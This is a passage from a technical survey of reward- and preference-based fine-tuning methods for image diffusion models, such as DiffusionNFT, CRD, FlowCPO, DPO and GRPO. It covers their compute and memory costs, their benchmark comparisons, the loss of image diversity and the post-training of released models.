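Here $\beta$ is not the price of a KL penalty but a setting for the size of the update. Expanding the squares shows what the loss does. Apart from terms that don't depend on $\theta$, it is the squared distance between $v_\theta$ and the target

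$$v_{\text{old}} + \frac{2r-1}{\beta}\,(v - v_{\text{old}})$$

multiplied by $\beta^2$. Suppose the old model predicts 0.5 for one number in the latent, the ordinary target is 0.8, and $\beta = 1$.

- For a very good image, with $r = 1$, the new target is 0.8, as in ordinary training.
- For an average image, with $r = 0.5$, it is 0.5 and the model stays where it is.
- For a very bad image, with $r = 0$, it is 0.2, the same distance on the other side.

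Reinforce Adjoint Matching (2026) gives the same targets in this example. A smaller $\beta$ moves the targets further and speeds up training. Zheng and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best solution moves the old velocity in the direction from bad images to good ones.

One round goes as follows.

1. Generate 24 images for each of 48 prompts with any sampler, keeping only the finished images.
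2. Score them and compute $r$.
3. Add noise to each image, compute the loss, and update the model.
4. Move the old model part of the way towards the new one by averaging their weights.

The last step controls stability. When the old model copied the new one completely after each round, rewards rose quickly, but training then collapsed. When it kept 90% of its previous weights, learning was slow. The team therefore started with fast copying and slowed it over time.

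Without the second term of the loss, which uses the bad images, the rewards collapsed almost at once. Deterministic samplers produced better training images than stochastic ones, especially for PickScore, which is sensitive to noise.

### Faster training, with more risk of drift

DiffusionNFT doesn't use classifier-free guidance in training or sampling. Without guidance, its starting model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, scores only 0.24 on GenEval. DiffusionNFT raised the score to 0.98 in about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 0.95 with guidance. Across four rewards, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO in wall-clock time. Some of the speed comes from dropping guidance, which roughly halves the number of network calls.

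Zheng and colleagues then trained one model on five rewards: GenEval, text accuracy, PickScore, CLIP similarity and HPSv2.1. The table compares it with three Flow-GRPO models, each trained on one reward.

| Model | Iterations | GenEval | Text | PickScore | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no guidance | none | 0.24 | 0.12 | 20.51 | 5.13 | −0.58 |
| Original, with guidance | none | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 5.36 | 0.85 |
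| Flow-GRPO on GenEval | over 5,000 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 22.51 | 5.32 | 1.06 |
| Flow-GRPO on text | 2,000 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
| Flow-GRPO on PickScore | 4,000 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 23.50 | 5.90 | 1.29 |
| DiffusionNFT on five rewards | 1,700 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 | 6.01 | 1.49 |

A single DiffusionNFT model came close to or beat each specialist model on that specialist's own task. The gains on the aesthetic score and ImageReward are encouraging because neither was a training reward. But both tend to correlate with PickScore and HPSv2.1, which were training rewards, and the comparison did not use human judges.

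Other comparisons are less one-sided. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with three preference scorers as rewards, Li and colleagues measured an HPSv2.1 score of 0.313 for DiffusionNFT, 0.331 for Flow-GRPO and 0.342 for their own MixGRPO. DiffusionNFT had the highest ImageReward score of the three, at 1.494, but DPO with freshly generated images reached 1.500. In *Flow-Factory*, Ping, Jia and colleagues (2026) reproduced the reward gains of both Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT on FLUX.1-dev in a single code base. They also found that storing the encoded prompts before training cut the time per step from 144 to 83 seconds, so engineering differences can account for part of a reported speed-up.

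DiffusionNFT's moving old model limits each update but doesn't tie the generator to the original model, so small changes can accumulate. Zhu and colleagues warn that this drift can encourage reward hacking. Some tasks also require changes to the method. *DNF-SR* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) applied DiffusionNFT to a one-step model that sharpens low-resolution photographs, but the results had visible grid patterns. It avoided these by computing the loss on decoded images and their features instead of latents. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends DiffusionNFT to generators that predict an average velocity over a longer step.

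### How online training came to resemble Diffusion-DPO

Diffusion-DPO trains on finished images, adds noise to them, and compares denoising errors. Online methods now do the same with images the model has just generated. The resemblance is clearest in Advantage Weighted Matching, whose loss Ping and colleagues give as

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[A(x_0)\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t, t) - (\epsilon - x_0)\rVert^2\big]$$

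For a group of two images, the advantages are +1 and −1. The loss is the error on the better image minus the error on the worse one, and its gradient has the same direction as Diffusion-DPO's for that pair, but Diffusion-DPO also scales the gradient by how badly the model currently ranks the two images.

Centered Reward Distillation (CRD) takes over Diffusion-DPO's implicit reward as well. An image's implicit reward is proportional to how much better the trained model denoises it than a reference model does:

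$$\hat{R}_\theta(x_0) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert v_\theta - v\rVert^2 - \lVert v_{\text{ref}} - v\rVert^2\Big]$$

In the ideal model, the implicit reward differs from the true reward by an unknown constant for each prompt. DPO cancels this constant by comparing two images. CRD instead subtracts a weighted average over the whole group from both rewards, then minimises the squared difference between the results.

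With two equally weighted images, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{4}\Big[\big(r_1 - r_2\big) - \big(\hat{R}_1 - \hat{R}_2\big)\Big]^2$$

If the true rewards differ by 2 and the implicit rewards by 1, the loss is 0.25, and training widens the implicit gap. Once that gap reaches 2, training stops widening it. Diffusion-DPO is trained only on which image won, so its loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

Zhu and colleagues add a KL penalty that keeps the model close to the original model with guidance, since people use it with guidance. The penalty adapts to the reward, so the model learns faster early on and exploits the scorer less later. They also generate images with a separate copy of the model, because training became unstable when the moving reference got too close to the current model. On GenEval and text accuracy, CRD reached rewards competitive with Flow-GRPO-style and forward-noising methods,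 trained faster and more stably, and showed less reward hacking on scorers it had not trained on.

*FlowCPO* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) applies DiffusionNFT's idea to fixed preference pairs, so it doesn't need to generate images during training. It trains $v_\theta^+$ on the winner and $v_\theta^-$ on the loser, with a moving average of the trained model as $v_{\text{old}}$. A simplified DPO loss for flow matching subtracts the loser's error, so it can keep falling without limit as the model gets worse at denoising losers. FlowCPO's loss is instead the sum of two errors, neither of which can go below zero. The loser pushes the velocity only as far as a mirrored target, like the 0.2 in the example above.

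When trained on image pairs generated by the original model, FlowCPO scored 0.84 on GenEval and 0.87 on text accuracy, compared with 0.81 and 0.74 for the flow-matching version of DPO. The Flow-GRPO paper reported 0.95 and 0.92, but that method has to keep generating and scoring new images during training. When the pairs came from other sources, FlowCPO still had the best GenEval score, but training only on the preferred image in each pair gave better results on several preference scorers.

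The methods now differ mainly in where their images and feedback come from.

| Method | Training images | Feedback | Model used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | Fixed dataset | Which image won | Original model |
| FlowCPO | Fixed dataset | Which image won | Moving average of the trained model |
| DiffusionNFT | Generated during training | Score relative to the group | Moving average of the trained model |
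| CRD | Generated during training | Score relative to the group | Moving average, with a penalty towards the original |

As in Reinforce Adjoint Matching, generating the images during training also makes forward noising a better approximation than it is in Diffusion-DPO.

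## Costs and gains of the methods side by side

What developers need to start training depends on whether a method generates its own images and how it uses the reward. The table compares six methods, with Flow-GRPO representing the policy-gradient methods of 2025. DRaFT-1 differentiates through only the last denoising step, while full DRaFT differentiates through all 50.

| Method | Training data | Reward model needed | Differentiable reward needed | Settings that matter most |
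|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | Prompts | Yes, or any scoring program | No | Clipping range, reward averages per prompt, when to stop |
| ReFL | Prompts, plus captioned images for the pretraining loss | Yes | Yes | Range of trained steps, weight of the reward loss, when to stop |
| DRaFT-1 | Prompts | Yes | Yes | Learning rate, LoRA scale, when to stop |
| Full DRaFT | Prompts | Yes | Yes | Gradient clipping, learning rate, when to stop |
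| Diffusion-DPO | Prompts with preference pairs | No | No | $\beta$, learning rate |
| Flow-GRPO | Prompts | Yes, or any scoring program | No | Amount of added noise, group size, KL weight |

Only Diffusion-DPO needs labelled images of its own. The other methods often use a reward model that someone else has trained on human comparisons, so they depend on earlier labelling work.

### Counting calls to the denoising network

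Most of the computation goes into running the denoising network, so we can roughly compare the methods by how many times they call it. One DDPO iteration generates 256 images in 50 steps each, which takes 12,800 calls. Training then runs the network again on every stored step, which takes another 12,800 calls, each with a backward pass.

DRaFT-1 needs only 12,800 calls for 256 images, because it trains on the last of each image's 50 sampling calls. Diffusion-DPO does no sampling. For 256 preference pairs, it calls the trained model 512 times with a backward pass and the reference model 512 times without one.

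A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the totals in the last column below count a call with both as three forward calls. They leave out the decoder, the reward model and classifier-free guidance, which doubles the number of calls when used. The memory column leaves out the text encoder, because developers can store its output before training.

| Method | Forward calls only | Calls with a backward pass | Length of the backward pass | Networks in memory | Total, in forward calls |
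|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO, per image | 50 | 50 | One denoiser call at a time | Denoiser, decoder, scorer (can run elsewhere) | 200 |
| ReFL, per image | 34.5 on average | 1 | One denoiser call, decoder, reward model | Denoiser, decoder, reward model | 37.5 |
| DRaFT-1, per image | 49 | 1 | One denoiser call, decoder, reward model | Denoiser, decoder, reward model | 52 |
| Full DRaFT, per image | 50 | 50 | 50 denoiser calls, decoder, reward model | Denoiser, decoder, reward model | 200 |
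| Diffusion-DPO, per pair | 2 | 2 | One denoiser call | Denoiser, reference model | 8 |
| Flow-GRPO, per image | 20 | 10 | One denoiser call at a time | Denoiser, reference model, decoder, scorer (can run elsewhere) | 50 |

DDPO and full DRaFT take the same computation per image. Full DRaFT's total includes gradient checkpointing, which runs every sampling step a second time. Flow-GRPO also calls the reference model at every step for its KL penalty, but it still takes a quarter of DDPO's computation because it samples in 10 steps instead of 50.

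### Memory

Peak memory depends on how many activations training must hold at once. DDPO makes 100 denoiser calls per image but holds the activations of only one call at a time. The 51 latents it stores for each of 256 images take about 0.4 GB in half precision. DRaFT-1 makes half as many calls, but its backward pass needs the activations of the denoiser, the decoder and the reward model at the same time. Full DRaFT would need hundreds of gigabytes without checkpointing.

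In newer models, the weights take up much of the memory. The 12 billion weights of FLUX.1-dev take up 24 GB in half precision, and a separate reference model would need another 24 GB. LoRA avoids this second copy. Ping and colleagues stored the encoded prompts and moved the frozen text encoders off the graphics processors, which lowered peak memory from 61 to 53 GB per processor.

A policy gradient needs only the reward's value, so the reward model doesn't have to share the generator's memory. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes running the reward models as remote services. A background process sends them each batch of images while the generator keeps working, so the generator spends almost no time waiting. This would be much harder with ReFL or DRaFT, because the remote service would have to return a gradient for every pixel, and the generator would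 have to keep its activations until the gradient arrived.

### From one update to a finished model

In their survey, Liu and colleagues rate the computation for RLHF methods as high and for DPO as moderate. Those ratings fit the computation per image or pair, but the total also depends on how many images or pairs a method needs. The table estimates that total for four training runs from earlier sections.

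| Training run | Base model | Images or pairs | Total, in forward calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO on the aesthetic score | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 50,000 images | 10 million |
| DRaFT-1 on HPSv2 | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 160,000 images | 8 million |
| Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic | SDXL | 4.1 million pairs | 33 million |
| Flow-GRPO on GenEval | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 5.8 million images | 290 million |

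These runs had different goals, and one call to a larger network takes more computation, so the totals can't be used to rank the methods by efficiency. But they show that a run can take a lot of computation even when each update takes little. Diffusion-DPO trains on each pair at one random noise level, and the pair's label is a choice that another person might not have made. The method probably needs so many pairs to average out this randomness.

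The comparison is similar in measured GPU time. Liang and colleagues put the Diffusion-DPO run on SDXL at 4,800 GPU-hours. Bergmeister and colleagues measured 0.70 GPU-hours per Flow-GRPO update, so the GenEval run, with more than 5,000 updates, took at least 3,500 GPU-hours.

When the reward is differentiable, training with reward gradients is much faster than training with policy gradients. AlignProp reached an HPSv2 score of 0.28 about 29 times faster than DDPO on the same hardware. In the SRPO paper's experiments on FLUX.1-dev, ReFL matched DanceGRPO's HPSv2.1 score in a thirtieth of the GPU-hours. The two comparisons gave similar factors despite using different base models and policy-gradient methods, so about 30 is a reasonable estimate for preference scorers. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* reports a much larger factor, but only for the aesthetic score.

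### Comparisons on one base model

Several studies have trained the same base model with different kinds of methods. The table shows how the methods ranked in these studies, leaving out Adjoint Matching, Direct-Align and SRPO.

| Measure | Base model | Order, best first | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reward, HPSv2.1 | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | DanceGRPO, ReFL, DDPO, DPO | DanceGRPO |
| HPSv2 after training on ImageReward | A flow-matching model | DRaFT-1, DRaFT-40, ReFL, original, DPO | Adjoint Matching |
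| Diversity after training on ImageReward | The same model | Original, DPO, DRaFT-40, ReFL, DRaFT-1 | Adjoint Matching |
| People's choice for image quality | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | AlignProp beat the original, ReFL and DDPO | AlignProp |
| Share of images people rated excellent | FLUX.1-dev | Original, DRaFT-LV, DanceGRPO, ReFL | SRPO |

The methods rank differently depending on the measure. Of the methods listed for the Adjoint Matching study, DRaFT-1 had the highest held-out score but the lowest diversity.

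The two human evaluations gave different results on whether reward gradients help. People clearly preferred AlignProp's images to those of Stable Diffusion v1.5, but in SRPO's evaluation neither ReFL nor DRaFT-LV improved on FLUX.1-dev. FLUX.1-dev is a much stronger model, so its own images may already have been better than the kind HPSv2.1 rewards. The judging also differed, since AlignProp's judges chose between two images and SRPO's graded each image separately.

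### Where the comparisons are unfair

DPO's low rankings are weak evidence about the published Diffusion-DPO method, because both studies used versions that trained on newly generated images. These tests compare loss functions, but don't measure what Diffusion-DPO can learn from a large set of human choices.

DPO's results vary between studies, so tuning may matter more than the choice of loss function. In the DanceGRPO study, DPO barely improved the model, raising its HPSv2.1 score by only 0.002. But in the MixGRPO study, DPO with newly generated images came out slightly ahead on ImageReward.

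The DRaFT paper compared its method with a version of ReFL that chose the trained step from the last 20 of 50, a wider range than the original ReFL used. This version therefore scored some rougher estimates of the finished image, which may have put ReFL at a disadvantage. For DDPO, the paper used results supplied by the method's inventors, which avoids the risk of a rival tuning it badly.

Two methods can also score equally on the rewards they were trained on but differ on other scores. Bergmeister and colleagues compared online methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. AWM stands for Advantage Weighted Matching.

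| Method | GenEval after GenEval training | ImageReward after GenEval training | PickScore after PickScore training | ImageReward after PickScore training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.64 | 0.82 | 21.79 | 0.82 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.95 | 1.03 | 23.31 | 1.28 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.95 | 0.30 | 23.29 | 1.23 |
| AWM | 0.83 | 0.67 | 23.39 | 1.27 |

Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT tied on GenEval, but ImageReward rose with Flow-GRPO and fell with DiffusionNFT. Training on PickScore produced no such gap, probably because PickScore and ImageReward both predict human choices.

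Part of the gap comes from guidance. DiffusionNFT and AWM generated their test images without it, because it lowered their scores on the trained task, while the original model and Flow-GRPO used it. In the DiffusionNFT paper's tests, the original model scored −0.58 on ImageReward without guidance, so DiffusionNFT's 0.30 is a large improvement on its starting point. AWM also trained on 48 prompts per update instead of the 72 used in its original paper, and scored lower than it did there.

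### Loss of diversity

*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) distinguishes two results of over-optimisation: semantic collapse, which makes the content of images unrecognisable, and diversity collapse, which makes the images too similar to one another. The paper checks for semantic collapse with scorers such as ImageReward and PickScore, and for diversity collapse by measuring the average distance between pairs of images with LPIPS and DreamSim.

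A high average score on a held-out reward model can't rule out diversity collapse, because the model scores each image separately. Ten copies of an image that scores 1.2 have the same average as ten different images that each score 1.2. *Fine-Grained GRPO for Precise Preference Alignment in Flow Models* (2025) follows a common practice of training on one reward model and testing on others. Such tests can reveal that a generator has exploited one reward model, but detecting a loss of variety requires a separate measure.

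GRPO does not directly reward variety among a model's images. It scores each image separately, so a near-copy of the best image in a group receives almost the same advantage. When all the images in a group start from the same noise, as in DanceGRPO, the group also doesn't show how much images vary between starting noises. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) criticises most of this research for improving efficiency while overlooking mode collapse (loss of diversity). *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* similarly argues that GRPO methods for image models mainly focus on increasing reward rather than preventing over-optimisation.

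The problem predates GRPO. In *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar used DDPO to train a generator of celebrity faces on the LAION aesthetic score. They compared 1,000 images generated before training with 1,000 generated afterward from the same random seeds. The average score rose from 5.11 to 5.58, but on a map of CLIP features the new images clustered around the original model's highest-scoring face.

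To find the cause, they began sampling with the trained model and switched to the original partway through. Changes in the early, noisy steps had the greatest effect on the images. Their remedy, hierarchical reward fine-tuning (HRF), therefore leaves the early steps out of some training runs:

1. Take a clean image and add noise up to a chosen intermediate step.
2. Denoise it several times with different fresh noise.
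3. Score the results and apply DDPO only to the steps after the chosen one.

The partly noised image already determines the broad features of the face, so training mostly changes the details. Barceló and colleagues report that HRF preserved diversity better than DDPO without lowering the average reward. They tested it on a face generator that takes no prompts, so the result may not hold for text-to-image models.

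Xu, Gao and colleagues concentrated training on the early steps instead. When they trained Qwen-Image-2.0 on all 40 steps, it began to exploit the reward within a few iterations. Training on a subset weighted towards the noisiest steps slowed this. Both findings can be right if training early steps narrows the range of compositions while training late steps damages textures, as the SRPO team's annotators had found.

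Training on only the later steps doesn't guarantee diverse images, though, because all the steps share the same weights. DRaFT-1 trains on only the last step, yet it had the lowest diversity in the Adjoint Matching comparison.

A KL penalty can help preserve diversity, as it did when Flow-GRPO trained on PickScore. In the Adjoint Matching study, the DPO loss kept almost all of the original model's diversity but lowered the held-out scores. A diversity figure therefore needs a quality score beside it, because a model that has learned nothing useful can still produce varied images.

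### What released models use

The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) compares the technical reports of ten image models published between April 2025 and April 2026. It finds that the developers have settled on a common sequence of pretraining, further training on better data, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and that they usually combine DPO and GRPO in the last stage.

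The table lists the preference training used for eight models. The details for Qwen-Image, Z-Image and Qwen-Image-2.0 come from their developers' reports, and the rest come from the survey.

| Model | Methods |
|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | DPO at larger scale, GRPO for small refinements |
| Z-Image | DPO, then GRPO with several rewards |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | MixGRPO and SRPO |
| LongCat-Image | DPO and MPO |
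| FireRed-Image-Edit | DiffusionNFT |
| JoyAI-Image | DiffusionNFT and Flow-GRPO |
| Wan-Image | DenseGRPO and ReFMA |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | GRPO-based training, then distillation |

MPO removes the delay of waiting for a whole group of images in large-scale GRPO training, and DenseGRPO rewards individual denoising steps. The survey lists SRPO as a variant of GRPO, but the SRPO that Shen and colleagues introduced follows a reward gradient. If HunyuanImage 3.0 uses the same method, a major released model still uses reward gradients. The survey's list of variants omits Seedream 3.0 and 4.0, although both are among its ten models.

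DPO often comes before GRPO, partly because it takes less compute. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes DPO as computationally efficient and easier to scale with stored preferences, while GRPO has to generate and score new images. DPO can therefore learn from a large dataset, and a shorter GRPO stage can correct the faults that remain in the model's current images. *Z-Image* (2025) uses its GRPO stage to improve realism, aesthetics and instruction following together, and reports that combining rewards worked significantly better than training on one.

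These reports show which methods developers chose, but give little evidence that another sequence would have worked less well.

### Qwen-Image-2.0 in detail

The report on Qwen-Image-2.0 gives a more detailed account of training at production scale. Xu, Gao and colleagues trained one model to generate images from text and another to edit them. The text-to-image rewards scored prompt match, aesthetics and portrait quality. Like DanceGRPO, the method adds up the advantages from the separate rewards, here with weights that depend on the kind of prompt. The team dropped prompts for which the original model's images all received similar rewards.

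The report calls this method GRPO-based, but the model generates its training images with a deterministic sampler, which doesn't provide the step likelihoods that an ordinary policy gradient needs. The loss may therefore be closer to DiffusionNFT's, which the report also describes.

Guidance again turned out to be an important setting. The team tried three arrangements:

- With guidance in both sampling and training, the images eventually became incoherent.
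- Without guidance in either, rewards rose, but the model lost some of its knowledge of styles and of what well-known people look like.
- With guidance only in sampling, training stayed stable and the model kept these abilities.

DDPO's inventors had kept guidance in training as well, so the best choice appears to depend on the model and the loss.

The reward models for prompt match and image quality are vision-language models that grade each image from 1 to 5. The team found that a reward model trained on people's grades led to better images than one trained on preference pairs, which are the usual choice. But they judged this from sample images, and the annotators followed different criteria for the grades and the pairs, so the label format may not explain the difference.

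Finally, the team combined the two specialist models by on-policy distillation. A student model generates images, and at each step it learns to match the velocity that the relevant specialist would predict from the same latent:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \lVert v_\theta(x_t, t, c) - v_{\text{teacher}}(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2\right]$$

The specialists use guidance, which doubles the number of model calls. The student learns to reproduce their guided predictions in a single call without guidance, so the finished model avoids this doubling. In the team's samples, the student's images looked better than those from one model trained on both tasks at once.

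On a public site where users vote between anonymous models, the text-to-image rating rose from 1115 to 1193. On the usual Elo scale, a 78-point lead means winning about 61% of direct comparisons. The editing rating rose by 93 points, which corresponds to about 63%. These votes are better evidence than automatic scores because they come from people outside the project. However, they measure the whole process, including the distillation, so GRPO's share of the gain is unknown.

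Correcting reward hacking still requires manual work. In October 2026, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* described training FLUX.2 [dev] and Ideogram 4 in two stages. The researchers first trained on rewards for general preference, faithfulness to the prompt and specific constraints. They then studied how the best resulting model had exploited those rewards, designed new rewards to correct the faults they found, and used these to train a second model.
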